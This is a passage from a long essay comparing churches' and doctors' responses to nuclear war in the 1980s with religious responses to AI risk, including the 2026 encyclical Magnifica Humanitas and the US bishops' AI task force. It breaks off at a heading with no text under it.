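The Methodist bishops thought nuclear weapons offended against God's sovereignty, but the Harvard theologian Gordon Kaufman thought they made the traditional idea of that sovereignty untenable. He developed the argument in a 1982 address to the American Academy of Religion and then in *Theology for a Nuclear Age* (1985). The Presbyterian pastor Thomas James, who has written a book about Kaufman, reconstructs the argument in PASTCF's *Theology for a Nuclear Age, Forty Years On* (2025).

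Kaufman started from the idea that people can use their freedom in ways that leave them, or their neighbors, less free. Nuclear war is the extreme case because it could end all human action. When one person dies by suicide, the things they valued can outlive them, and others may learn something or show compassion. If humanity kills itself, Kaufman argued, all human values are lost too, and nobody is left to benefit from any good that might follow.

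Christians had traditionally believed that God governs history and is bringing it to a good end. Kaufman thought this belief was dangerous because people who are sure that God will step in have less reason to take full responsibility for preventing a war, and he thought anything less would be inadequate. He therefore gave up the belief that God guarantees a good end. He kept the word "God" because it reminds people, including those who control nuclear weapons, that their powers are limited and their values open to question.

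This is a lot to ask of a believer, and James doubts that it is necessary. Kaufman assumed that the more God controls, the less people are responsible for. James points to theologians such as Kathryn Tanner, who hold that God's action enables human action. On that view, God might preserve humanity through people who prevent wars, and a Christian could trust in providence and still work as hard as Kaufman wanted. James also questions whether a constant sense of emergency helps anyone act well.

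Kaufman's later work softened the claim that nuclear weapons had changed everything. By 1993 he was using "God" to mean the creativity at work in the universe, which would go on producing value after humans were gone. James suggests that a nuclear ending looks somewhat less unique if humanity was going to die out eventually anyway. It still seems to matter a great deal whether the ending comes in this century by human choice.

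### Survival as an idol

Willimon accused the bishops of an idolatry of their own. He thought that they, like the generals, wanted above all to survive, and that a peace built on fear might mean accepting the enslavement of Eastern Europe. He said churches hadn't protested in 1946 because the bomb was then "our bomb". He wrote that for Christians, history had already reached its turning point in the death of Jesus. He thought they should work for peace, but that it wasn't their task to save the world.

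Although a pacifist, his Duke colleague Stanley Hauerwas criticized the bishops' letter in the essay *A Pacifist Response to In Defense of Creation* (1986). Weigel quoted his objections at length in the Ethics and Public Policy Center's *The Hauerwas Theses* (1987). The bishops had written that loving one's enemies is essential "even to our survival". Hauerwas replied that such love might equally get Christians killed, and that they would owe it to their enemies anyway. He also called it "promethean" to suppose that nuclear weapons let people destroy God's creation.

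Hauerwas was right about the passage on enemies, which makes a commandment sound like a safety measure. His other objection is weaker. Humans cannot destroy the stars or, if Christians are right, defeat God's final purpose. But Hauerwas himself accepted that the species might die when he spoke of a destiny that "even the death of the human species" could not erase, and the bishops' argument depends only on that possibility. A steward protects an estate because it belongs to someone else, and he can do so without thinking his own survival is the highest good.

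The Methodist ethicist Paul Ramsey wrote the fullest reply, *Speak Up for Just War or Pacifism*. The bishops had tried to avoid the choice in its title. Ramsey had long defended just war against pacifists, and Providence (2019) describes the book as his last on the subject. Hauerwas contributed an epilogue, although he and Ramsey disagreed about whether a Christian may ever fight. According to the publisher's summary, Ramsey (1988) compared the Methodist letter in detail with the Catholic one and found that theological flaws in the Methodist letter led to gaps in its moral argument and "strangely utopian politics".

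The worry about utopianism was common among conservative Protestants. The National Association of Evangelicals said in its guidelines on peace and security that its understanding of the human condition "armors us against naive utopianism". Christians usually trace that understanding to the Fall in Genesis 3, when the first humans disobey God. If people are sinful, a government would be foolish to rely on a rival's promises for its safety. But James cites the biblical scholar Claus Westermann, who read the same early chapters of Genesis as stories about people who try to exceed their limits and suffer for it. On that reading, the chapters give at least as much reason to distrust people who own thousands of warheads as to distrust a rival's promises.

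### Prophecy and the end of the world

Some Christians doubted that human extinction was possible. The Bible ends with a city free of evil and full of people, and Plough's *Will History End in Nuclear War* observes that this promise doesn't seem to leave room for humanity to destroy itself, which it treats as a hard problem for theology. Others found the promise reassuring. Christianity Today's *One Cheer for Carl Sagan* describes a speaker who argued that believers need not fear nuclear destruction, because God is in control and the Bible predicts a different ending. The magazine's editor took this to imply that trying to do anything about the danger would be "sheer folly".

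The editor saw some truth in the speaker's premise but called his ethical conclusion antibiblical. The editor argued that Christians must give a thirsty man water even though water isn't heaven, and must work for peace as hard as Sagan did. The editor also held that religious liberty matters more than life, and so rejected unilateral disarmament. A simpler objection to the speaker is that a promise of humanity's survival doesn't guarantee Chicago's. As Willimon noted, Jesus foretold the fall of the temple in Jerusalem, and it fell while the world went on. Christians who trust God to prevent human extinction can therefore still have every other reason to prevent a nuclear war.

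Dispensationalism is a Protestant system that divides history into eras and reads biblical prophecy as a guide to the last of them. *Waiting for Armageddon* (2020), an essay on the theology of deterrence, says that its followers long for the end of history and that fundamentalists may even look favorably on nuclear war as God's retribution. For someone who believes this, the duty to look after the earth will soon end. Vision's *No End in Sight* interprets Jesus's warning about a time of unequaled anguish more gently, saying he foresaw that humans might annihilate themselves and that God would have to intervene. This is close to the Methodist bishops' view of the danger, but it leaves the rescue to God.

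Willimon took his text from Luke's version of the same speech, in which Jesus tells his followers not to be terrified by wars and tumults, and used it to call for calm witness. Liberal Christians used the imagery of Armageddon to warn against deterrence. Many of these people would have agreed that the earth belongs to God, but they disagreed about how the world would end and how much of that was up to them. These disagreements are likely to matter just as much when a congregation hears that AI could cause human extinction.

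## How churches have applied their teaching to AI

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, a papal teaching letter to the whole Catholic Church, is devoted to artificial intelligence. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity") on May 15, 2026. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), that was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII applied old Catholic teaching about property, wages and employers' duties to the new industrial economy.

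Catholic doctrine, at least, therefore already applies to AI. Leo could write about AI without first changing what the church taught about persons, work or government. This is amplification, which is a good sign under the test of mission fit. But he drew on Catholic social teaching, the body of doctrine on work, wealth and political life that grew out of *Rerum Novarum*. The American bishops of 1983 had drawn mainly on doctrine about war, which deals with a different kind of danger.

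### Dignity, work and power

Leo starts from human dignity, the belief that every person has a God-given worth that doesn't depend on what they can do. On this view, a machine that outperformed people at everything would not reduce anyone's worth. Catholic World Report's *U.S. bishops hear update on Church’s efforts to address AI* (2026) quotes paragraph 15, where Leo writes of "the pressing duty to remain profoundly human".

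Pope Leo told AI scientists in October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risked obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. This helps in thinking about loss of control, where perhaps nobody wanted the harm. If the system can't be guilty, the people who built and released it have to answer for what it does.

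The common good is the set of conditions that lets everyone in a society live well. The idea applies quite easily to frontier AI risk, since a company that gambles with everyone's safety for its own gain puts a private good above a common one. But no one can work out from the teaching how large the gamble is.

Subsidiarity, which is less familiar outside the church, is the principle that a larger body should not take over decisions that a smaller one, such as a family, a town or a trade union, can make for itself. Pius XI gave it its classic form in 1931. Applied to AI, it seems to favor letting each school choose its own software over having a distant company choose for every school. But under the same principle, the larger body should step in when smaller ones can't cope, and John XXIII used this reasoning in 1963 to argue for a worldwide public authority. The reasoning could also support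 a worldwide limit on AI, because no single country can slow a race among several. Leo's October address supports a similar conclusion, because he said that many of the ethical principles for AI were already known but that people lacked institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice.

Catholic social teaching has also distrusted concentrated economic power since 1891. In August 2026, Leo told Catholic legislators that algorithms were creating a new form of domination, and he warned of "economic colonialism" and a threat to the family (Gioino 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*). The worry about economic power applies more to frontier AI than it did to nuclear weapons, because a few private companies decide what the most capable AI systems will be, whereas governments held the warheads.

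The church's teaching on work is the least useful for addressing the danger of an AI system that nobody could stop. It gives the church a great deal to say about wages and layoffs, but such a system would be just as dangerous if everyone had kept their jobs.

### A slower pace without a ban

The encyclical comes closest to frontier AI risk in paragraph 98, where Leo acknowledges that human understanding of these systems is limited, and in paragraphs 106 and 107, where he asks for slower development. Together these passages suggest that if people don't understand what they are building, they have a reason to build it more slowly, whether or not they expect disaster. The bishops made a similar argument in 1983 when they put the burden of proof on those who thought a nuclear war could stay limited.

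In paragraph 110 of the encyclical, Leo calls on people to "disarm" AI. He regards AI as a valuable tool, so he probably means that people should take it out of the contest for power rather than get rid of it. The word is not necessarily an echo of the nuclear freeze, because Leo uses it broadly. On the evening of his election in May 2025 he wished the world a peace that was "unarmed and disarming", and a few days later he asked journalists to disarm their language.

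In 1983 the bishops forbade attacks on cities without exception, so a Catholic officer in a missile silo knew which order to refuse. *Magnifica Humanitas* mostly sets conditions under which developing and using AI is acceptable. A Catholic engineer at an AI company will learn from it that her work should serve human dignity and the common good, and that the industry should go more slowly, but she will find it harder to tell which tasks to refuse.

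The contrast is real but can be overstated, because Leo's treatment of AI is much closer to the bishops' conditional acceptance of deterrence than to their rule about cities. It probably has the same weakness. Just as a government could accept the bishops' conditions and keep its missiles, a company can accept Leo's and keep training larger models, unless someone specifies what pace is slow enough.

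It seems that a church could have flatly prohibited releasing an AI system that people can't correct or stop. Such a rule would follow fairly directly from the idea that responsibility always stays with humans, and it would forbid the central act in a loss of control, as the older rule forbade attacking a city. But it would be hard to apply. Anyone can see that a city is full of civilians, while engineers disagree about whether they could stop a given AI system, and the company that built it usually has the best evidence. A bishop who tried to enforce the rule would face disputed expert judgments, much as his predecessors did with the 60 targets in Moscow.

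### Just war and autonomous weapons

In paragraph 192, Pope Leo calls just-war theory outdated, though he keeps a right of self-defense. Some American Protestants said much the same in the 1980s, but the claim carries more weight coming from a pope.

The reservation for self-defense preserves more of just war doctrine than the word "outdated" suggests. Anyone who allows self-defense still has to say how much force a defender may use and against whom, questions the doctrine answers with the principles of proportionality and discrimination. Even so, paragraph 192 complicates the usual comparison, in which AI lacks a doctrine that suits it as well as just war suited nuclear weapons, because the Pope now thinks that standard is inadequate for war.

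Leo discusses weapons in paragraphs 197 to 200. A rule of the 1983 type is easiest to write for weapons, and the Vatican already had one. Pope Francis told the leaders of the G7 countries in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to kill a human being, and asked them to ban autonomous weapons. Leo has extended the point beyond the battlefield. *Pope Leo XIV to the World's Governments* (Hale, 2026) quotes him telling an institute of public administrators in August 2026 that a serious problem today was that "decisions concerning human life are being entrusted to machines". He also asked whether humanity might become a "victim of its own inventions". In October he included decisions about life, freedom and the use of force among those that must stay under human oversight.

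The Vatican had already connected autonomous weapons with extinction in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that two of its departments published in January 2025 under Francis. In its discussion of these weapons, the note reports that some AI researchers worry that AI could threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity, and it says the danger deserves serious attention. It also repeats the Second Vatican Council's call to judge war with "an entirely new attitude", which the American bishops had also quoted in 1983.

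Because the Vatican's note discusses the danger in the context of war, a reader could easily conclude that AI threatens humanity because armies might use it. Most researchers who worry about extinction also have in mind a system built by a company for ordinary commercial reasons, with no military involvement. The doctrine on war gave the Vatican a way to take the danger seriously, but it also narrowed the danger to the kind the doctrine already covered.

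### What Leo has said about catastrophe and a pause

Leo's most direct comments on catastrophe came on September 28, 2026, on a flight home from France, when a reporter asked what the United States and China should do to prevent catastrophic risks from AI. President Donald Trump had called concerns about AI going rogue a "hoax". Leo said the concerns were not "fake news" and suggested that people who dismissed them were seeking some benefit, financial or otherwise (Winfield, *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’*). He added that he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night. *Pope Leo is not ‘in panic mode’ about an A.I. catastrophe* (Dulle, 2026) also reports his warning that "we can't just sit back".

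Leo was less definite about what to do. He wanted political leaders, AI leaders and social organizations to meet and discuss what was happening and what might follow. He had asked for more in his encyclical, where he wanted strong regulation and a slowdown. Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’*, notes that Leo had been discussing a pause long before the alarm of September.

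That alarm came from inside the industry. *Experts* (Christian, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had urged a slowdown, and that close to 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement asking the U.S. government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. Two Catholic specialists supported the calls. Matthew Harvey Sanders, whose company makes a chatbot trained on church teaching, called them "reasonable" and "overdue". Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University and a member of a Vatican working group on AI, argued that the people closest to the technology know best what it can do, so others should respect their judgment.

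Green's argument is sensible up to a point. The bishops of 1983 also relied on insiders, such as General Collins, but Collins no longer commanded anyone, while Amodei and Altman still run their companies. That could make their warnings more believable, since a slowdown would presumably cost them money, or less believable, since alarming descriptions of a product also advertise its power. Leo also appeared beside Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah at the encyclical's launch in May 2026, an event popes do not usually attend. The church and at least one AI company seem to have recruited each other, whereas in the freeze years campaigners recruited clergy. Winfield describes the launch as part of a Vatican effort to engage Silicon Valley.

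The words now used for AI, "slowdown", "pace" and "pause", are not yet as exact as "freeze" was. Forsberg had specified which activities would stop and which two governments would stop them, so a bishop could vote for a definite proposal. A bishop who wants to support a slower pace for AI first has to decide which activities should slow down, who should slow them, and relative to what pace.

### The American bishops' task force

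Soon after the encyclical, members of the U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops, the successor to the body that wrote the nuclear letter, met AI experts and representatives of technology companies. In September 2026 the bishops set up a Task Force on Preserving Human Dignity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence. Its chairman is Oscar Cantú, the bishop of San José, whose diocese includes Silicon Valley. Christian (2026), in *US bishops form new task force over AI concerns*, reported that bishops were in contact with both tech leaders and lawmakers.

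Cantú gave the bishops an update in Baltimore on November 18. He wanted the church to approach AI with "neither naïve enthusiasm nor unfounded fear", and he asked how anyone could separate fact from hyperbole when AI was in several headlines every day. Like Leo, he compared the present with the industrial revolution. The task force plans to train bishops, work with Catholic universities on AI education and press for safeguards in public policy.

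Crux's *US Catholic bishops’ new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections* (2026) describes the policy goals in more detail. Cantú said the task force would help lobby lawmakers for "clear guardrails on the development and use of AI", monitor AI's effects on jobs, and speak up for workers. The bishops worry particularly about young people's use of AI. The bioethicist Charles Camosy, one of the task force's three academic consultants, said he mostly brings concerns about health care and keeping human beings at its center. The bishops also approved new investment guidelines that rule out companies whose AI fails to safeguard human dignity.

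The November program addresses serious concerns about jobs, children and patients, but little in it deals with large-scale misuse or loss of control. Guardrails on "development" could in principle limit the most dangerous systems. In Crux's account, Cantú did not ask for a slowdown, although the Pope had asked for one in May and had defended the experts' fears in September.

One likely reason is that bishops know little about the technology. In a video the conference produced, Cantú said that people who ask what bishops know about technology are right that "we don't know much", though the bishops were learning quickly. The bishops of 1980 also knew little about warheads, but they could start from a rule about civilians that they understood well and learn the rest as they went. Cantú's committee understands dignity equally well, and it has started with the problems it can answer most clearly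 by appealing to dignity.

### Protestant, Jewish and Muslim voices

Outside the Catholic Church, two evangelical pastors came closest to naming a forbidden act. In May 2025 Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, who had both advised Trump, wrote him an open letter about AI. They favored rapid development of tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but opposed building autonomous machines that are smarter than humans and that nobody knows how to control. This distinguishes what companies should build from what they shouldn't, much as the rule against attacking cities distinguishes permitted targets from forbidden ones. But the letter represented only the two pastors' views, since no denomination had voted on it.

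The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a milder resolution in 2023. It asked leaders in government, business and the church to develop, regulate and use AI with great care and to respect the unique nature of human beings. Its concern with human uniqueness is close to Leo's and rests on the same verse of Genesis, in which God makes humans in his own image.

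A Vatican academy launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft and IBM in 2020. In January 2023 Jewish and Muslim leaders, including the Muslim scholar Abdallah bin Bayyah and a rabbi from the Chief Rabbinate of Israel, came to the Vatican to sign it. Signatories commit themselves to principles such as transparency, inclusion and reliability. These principles concern how people should design AI, and signatories can hold any view on whether to pause its development.

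Some religious figures signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the statement in October 2025. The signers included Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. Like the evangelical pastors, he acted as an individual.

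The religious statements of 2025 and 2026 differ a good deal in what worries their authors and in what they want done.

| Statement | Main concerns | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| *Antiqua et Nova*, January 2025 | Dignity and weapons, with extinction treated under weapons | Careful use, and a ban on autonomous weapons |
| Moore and Rodriguez, May 2025 | Loss of control | No uncontrollable systems smarter than humans; rapid progress on other AI |
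| *Magnifica Humanitas*, May 2026 | Dignity, work, concentrated power, weapons | Regulation and a slower pace |
| Leo's remarks of September 2026 | Catastrophe | Talks among political leaders, AI leaders and social organizations |
| Leo's address of October 2026 | Personhood, and decisions about life, freedom and force | Human oversight and international institutions |
| U.S. bishops' task force, November 2026 | Workers, young people, dignity | Regulation, education and help for displaced workers |

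The statements on AI most concerned with catastrophe come from individuals, including a pope answering a reporter's question. Statements that institutions issued through their own procedures mostly concern dignity, work and careful use of the technology. By contrast, the Catholic and Methodist bishops took their strong positions on nuclear weapons by formal vote.

### Fast adoption, or adoption of something else

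One can read this record as a quick response. Pope Leo named AI as one of humanity's biggest challenges within days of his election. He had written an encyclical about it three and a half years after ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI to a mass public, appeared in November 2022. An encyclical also ranks above a letter from one country's bishops. By September 2026, Leo was publicly contradicting an American president about AI. The ease with which all this happened suggests that doctrine is not the obstacle to church action on AI.

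A less favorable reading is that churches have taken up a different issue from frontier AI risk, though it involves the same technology. A parish that protects teenagers from chatbots and helps laid-off clerks is following Catholic social teaching, but it does not reduce frontier risk. If lawmakers passed every safeguard for children and workers that the bishops want, lawmakers and bishops might feel that they had dealt with AI even though that risk remained.

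The second reading no longer fits the Pope, who wants a slower pace and has said that people should take fears of catastrophe seriously. It describes the American bishops fairly well so far, but it may not for long, because everyday concerns can lead people to larger ones. Ketelaars's finding about protest messages suggests that a congregation will listen more readily to a talk about its children's phones than to one about systems that escape control. A bishop who has spent a year asking companies how they protect children will also know whom to ask there about the larger risks.

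It is also early. Bernardin sent out the first draft of the nuclear letter about 19 months after the meeting that led to his committee. Two months into that work, nobody could have predicted what the final letter would contain. A task force starting in September 2026 on the same schedule would have a draft in April 2028. Winfield reports that Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet.

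## Why doctors treated nuclear war as a question of prevention

Doctors in the early 1980s had no equivalent of just-war doctrine. They relied on the prevention ethic, the principle that doctors must help prevent harms, above all those they cannot treat. In April 1982 the regents of the internists' society applied it to nuclear war. Their position paper, the American College of Physicians' *The Medical Consequences of Radiation Accidents and Nuclear War*, called prevention "the only reasonable medical response" to nuclear weapons. The argument has four steps:

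- Doctors have a duty to protect human life.
- After a nuclear attack they could not treat the injured.
- Doctors must try to prevent what they cannot treat.
- Preventing nuclear war is therefore part of medical work.

Doctors put most of their research into the claim about treatment, because they could test it by counting people, beds and hours.

### Ten minutes per patient

In 1961 Bernard Lown, a Harvard cardiologist, went reluctantly to hear a British peace campaigner talk about the arms race. Lown worked on sudden cardiac death, and it struck him that nuclear weapons were a greater threat to human survival. He began meeting at home with about a dozen colleagues, who went on to found Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR). The group worked out what an attack would do to medical care in Boston, as Lown recounts in his memoir, *Prescription For Survival*. The New England Journal of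 Medicine published the results in May 1962.

The group assumed that ten weapons with the combined force of 56 million tons of TNT would hit Massachusetts. Of the 2,875,000 people in greater Boston, a million would die at once, another million would be fatally injured, and 500,000 more would be injured but would probably survive. About 650 of the area's 6,500 physicians would be unhurt and able to work.

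The group estimated that there would be roughly 1,700 acutely injured people per doctor. At ten minutes per patient, a doctor working 20 hours a day would need 14 days to see everyone once. Lown gives a range of eight to 14 days. His own casualty totals imply about 2,300 injured people per doctor and 19 days, so the group presumably left out some of those who would die quickly.

During those ten minutes, the doctor would have no X-rays, laboratory tests, blood, plasma, drugs or bed to offer. Lown's 12-year-old daughter, Anne, counted the hospital beds in the blast, fire and radiation zones for the study, and had nightmares about it for years.

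The result doesn't depend much on the exact inputs. If three times as many doctors survived, the last patient would still wait almost five days, far too long for someone with internal bleeding or severe burns. It does depend on the assumption that no help would come from outside the city. That assumption was reasonable for an attack of this size, which would very likely have hit the rest of the country too, but it makes Boston an easy case for the argument.

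### Burn beds

A single bomb on one city is a harder case because the rest of the country could send help. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 report by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, describes a one-megaton explosion in Detroit with no other city hit. The area had 63 hospitals with about 18,000 beds. The blast would destroy 55 percent of the beds and severely damage another 15 percent. That would leave about 5,000 beds for nearly half a million injured people, or one for every hundred.

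Burns were the worst problem, because a single patient can need an enormous amount of care. The College's paper cited a case from Howard Hiatt, dean of the Harvard School of Public Health, in which a 22-year-old man had third-degree burns over 85 percent of his body. He received 281 units of plasma and 147 units of red blood cells, had six operations, and died on the thirty-third day. Lown said in The Harvard Crimson's *Prevention When There Is No Cure* that 20 to 30 burn victims would saturate Boston's hospitals in normal times.

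Herbert Abrams, a Stanford physician, compared medical supply with demand in more detail. The table gives estimates from his *Medical Supply and Demand in a Post-Nuclear-War World* (1986) for a one-megaton explosion in the air over Detroit.

| Resource | Needed | Left in the whole United States | Left in Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn beds | 42,000 | 1,333 | 41 |
| Intensive care beds | 134,000 | 61,000 | 1,900 |
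| All hospital beds | 352,000 | about 1.34 million | 41,000 |
| Units of whole blood | 1.28 million | 57,000 | 1,800 |

These figures are rough. Abrams estimated Detroit's needs as 2 percent of those for an all-out attack, because Detroit would have about 2 percent as many injured. But the shortage of burn beds is so large that even a large error in the estimate wouldn't eliminate it.

Community hospitals were about 73 percent full, which would have left around 360,000 ordinary beds empty nationwide, roughly what Detroit needed. Abrams also thought the country would have enough medical staff if they could get there, but blocked roads and fallout would make that very difficult. Still, after a single bomb, the claim that doctors could not treat the injured is right about severe burns and somewhat exaggerated for broken bones.

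Using a federal scenario for an all-out war of 6,559 megatons, Abrams estimated that there would be 32 million injured survivors and 48,000 working doctors, or one for every 663 patients. Sixty-four people would need each remaining hospital bed, and there would probably be no burn units left.

These numbers support the College's statement that no "adequate" medical response was possible. The Boston group had gone further in 1962, writing that medicine had "not even a token benefit" to offer. That is too strong, since a doctor with morphine can still relieve a dying person's pain.

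### Why it had to be doctors

Most doctors understand the duty to protect life as a duty to their patients. Lown thought the medical oath also made doctors responsible for "the well-being of the human family". Public health had long taken a similar view, and the College quoted the nineteenth-century pathologist Rudolf Virchow, who wanted medicine to enter "the larger political and social life of our time".

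Not everyone in medicine agreed. When Lown first described the Boston articles to Joseph Garland, the journal's editor, Garland turned them down as political and joked that the Massachusetts Medical Society would fire him for printing them. Lown left the manuscripts with him on a Friday, and by Monday Garland had read them and changed his mind. Lown was recalling this more than 40 years later, but it's plausible that the tables of casualties persuaded Garland because they looked like medicine. Lown expected the Pentagon to attack the findings, but people in the military services sent in close to 600 requests for reprints.

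Doctors already turned to prevention when they could not treat an infectious disease effectively. Rabies, for example, is almost always fatal once symptoms appear, so doctors vaccinate people soon after a bite. Hiatt applied the same reasoning to nuclear war in a 1980 article, "Preventing the Last Epidemic", and other doctors soon spoke of the "final epidemic". In October 1981 Hiatt and 13 other scientists met at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences in the Vatican. Coleman (1982), in *The Hospital Response*, quotes their statement that attention must turn to prevention when treatment is ineffective or its costs are insupportable. The group thought both were true of nuclear war.

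Doctors have a proven vaccine for rabies but nothing similar for war, which is an important limit to the comparison. An asteroid heading for Boston would also overwhelm the hospitals, but nobody would expect doctors to deflect it. Prevention matters more when a harm can't be treated, but that doesn't show that doctors are the people who can prevent it.

The argument therefore also needs the premise that doctors have something useful to contribute. Lown, Abrams and their colleagues Eric Chivian and James Muller supported this premise in the New England Journal in March 1981. In a passage that the College quoted, they pointed out that people respect physicians as teachers and that physicians are used to explaining complicated science. If citizens and leaders underestimated what a nuclear war would do, doctors could correct them, and better-informed leaders might be less willing to risk one.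 This is sensible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence about burn beds.

In 1982, the physician Christine Cassel and the philosopher Andrew Jameton treated doctors' response to nuclear war as a question of professional ethics. Any special duty doctors have must come from something particular to doctors. Their knowledge of injuries and the public's trust in them are good grounds for a duty to inform people, but it is harder to see how either gives them a special duty to support one weapons policy over another.

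The whole argument was in print well before the freeze campaign, so doctors did not invent the principle to suit it. American and Soviet doctors founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) in 1980. IPPNW's *A brief history* opens with Lown's 1981 call for doctors to explore "a new province of preventive medicine, the prevention of nuclear war". The Boston articles had ended with almost the same sentence in 1962.

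### What the medical bodies endorsed

According to *Accidental Nuclear War* (Forrow, Blair and colleagues, 1998), many medical organizations in the 1980s named the prevention of nuclear war as one of the profession's most important goals. Those organizations had made quite different commitments.

In December 1981 the American Medical Association resolved to help inform the federal government and to prepare materials for doctors and the public on the medical consequences of nuclear war. In 1983 the British Medical Association published an inquiry that found that even a one-megaton attack on Britain would produce more casualties than the National Health Service could handle. Readers could accept this medical finding whatever their view on British missiles.

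The American College of Physicians endorsed prevention. To that end, it called for more education for professionals and the public, and asked the federal government to "continue" and emphasize international talks on mutual nuclear disarmament. The College named no weapon or treaty and did not endorse the freeze. Because it asked the government to continue talks, a member who supported President Reagan's arms policy could vote for the paper without much discomfort.

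IPPNW eventually campaigned for a specific measure, an end to nuclear tests, with posters that showed a hand writing the demand on a prescription pad. But doctors joined IPPNW because they opposed nuclear war, whereas the AMA and the College represented doctors who had joined for other reasons.

### The hospital-beds dispute

Civilian hospitals had to decide what the prevention ethic required in practice when the Defense Department planned to use them during a war overseas. The department had about 18,000 beds of its own and wanted another 50,000 through a program called the Civilian-Military Contingency Hospital System. According to Coleman, a hospital that signed the standard contract agreed to provide 50 to 80 beds if the president declared a national emergency, and to take part in a yearly exercise. The department would pay the hospital's regular charges.

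The plan's own literature made many doctors suspicious. It predicted a war that would produce casualties "at a higher rate than any other war in history", and PSR thought only nuclear weapons could do that. PSR also counted 112,000 beds already available to the military. Adding 50,000 more would bring the total above the 153,000 casualties of the entire Vietnam War, according to *This Date in UCSF History* (1982) in Synapse, the student newspaper of a San Francisco medical campus. But Vietnam's total is a poor guide because those casualties were spread over many years, and a short, intense war could fill hospitals much faster.

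Several Catholic hospitals refused to join the plan. The Sisters of Mercy of Burlingame, California, told their hospitals not to sign because they believed that a conventional war would inevitably turn nuclear. Mary's Help Hospital in Daly City withdrew an earlier pledge, saying that it didn't want to deceive the public about what medicine could do. The archbishop of San Francisco, John Quinn, had urged Catholic hospitals to oppose the plan if it assumed that doctors could respond effectively to nuclear war. He cited the medical community's conclusions, so doctors were by then influencing what a bishop asked of his church.

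Other refusals had more mixed motives. The University of California said that the plan conflicted with state privacy law and that its hospitals already had emergency programs. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, one member of the city hospital's planning board said that taking part "could be interpreted as pro-nuclear". Another member mentioned the hospital's small size and a wish not to look unpatriotic. *Hospital Rejects War Injury Plan* (Baughman, 1981) reports that two other Harvard-affiliated hospitals declined to join formally but unofficially committed 105 and 25 beds. Brigham and Women's, successor to the hospital where Lown had taught, pledged 50 beds.

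Supporters of taking part argued first from the needs of the wounded. John Beary, a physician and senior Pentagon health official, estimated that in a conventional war in Europe only one in ten wounded Americans would get the lifesaving care they needed, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Will America Be Able to Treat Its Battlefield Wounded?* In earlier wars the military had time to build hospitals and train staff, but *The Civilian-Military Contingency Hospital System (CMCHS) in the USA* (1985) explains that the next one might start with very little warning. William Winkler, a general and physician who ran an Army hospital in San Francisco, compared soldiers to firemen, who don't choose the fire and can't start planning on the day it breaks out. The Association of the United States Army was angrier, and its *Doctors Obstructing Plans for Combat Medical Care* accused PSR's doctors of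 putting political goals ahead of the lives of fellow citizens in uniform.

Pentagon officials denied designing the plan for nuclear casualties but wouldn't rule them out. Beary wrote that it would be "absurd to deny the possibility" of nuclear use while the weapons existed. Coleman, a priest who taught moral theology, considered this possibility decisive because it meant that a plan for large wars would encourage preparations for catastrophe.

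But doctors can treat soldiers with gunshot wounds, so the claim that treatment would be impossible doesn't apply to them. To justify refusal, PSR had to show that the pledges made nuclear war more likely, by enough to outweigh the harm refusal would do to soldiers in a war that stayed conventional. J. Alexander McMahon, president of the American Hospital Association, said he could not understand how refusing beds would deter a nuclear war. Howard Brody, a physician and philosopher at Michigan State University, wanted doctors to boycott civil defense, but in *The Family Physician and Nuclear War* (1982) he expressly left the hospital-bed plan out of his argument insofar as it dealt only with military casualties from abroad.

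The AMA endorsed the Pentagon's plan and also promised to teach the public about nuclear war. These positions were consistent, because a doctor can believe that the casualties of a nuclear war would be untreatable and still want hospital beds ready for a non-nuclear one.

The refusals drew attention but did not stop the program, and by March 1982, 433 hospitals had committed nearly 36,000 beds. Some of the plan's critics had no interest in disarmament. The GAO, Congress's auditor, found basic problems in the planning (*Implementation of a Civilian-Military Contingency Hospital System Should Be Suspended*, 1979), although Coleman notes that in 1980 it recommended a system that would also include veterans' hospitals. Officials later reused the idea for earthquakes and other civilian disasters. *National Disaster Medical System* (1986) describes a successor with 100,000 pledged beds, which would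 also serve in an overseas conventional war.

### Strategy and deterrence

Critics said that doctors knew nothing about strategy, and Brody largely agreed. He wrote that medical training does not make anyone an expert in foreign affairs or arms negotiations, and he thought a doctor who posed as one would probably hurt the cause. He proposed that doctors speak with authority about injuries and hospitals, and question candidates about arms policy as ordinary voters. This answers the objection as long as doctors keep to those roles.

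Deterrence was a more serious problem. In April 1981 Helen Caldicott, the pediatrician who led PSR, said that higher defense spending could only help start a war. Pentagon spokesman Mark Foutch replied in Synapse's *This Date in UCSF History* (1981) that the military was trying to avoid a war by making an attack too damaging for the attacker. Foutch could have accepted every figure about burn beds and still held this view. If deterrence works, missile crews also help prevent nuclear war, and the medical evidence can't show whether it works.

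Doctors who answered this had to go beyond their medical expertise. The College's paper mentioned new weapons "more likely to provoke than to deter", which may have been right but is a judgment about Soviet and American leaders. Brody was alarmed that officials seemed to be abandoning deterrence for the idea that the United States could win a nuclear war. Many strategists shared this objection, which applies to only one version of nuclear strategy.

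### Could civil defense have saved lives?

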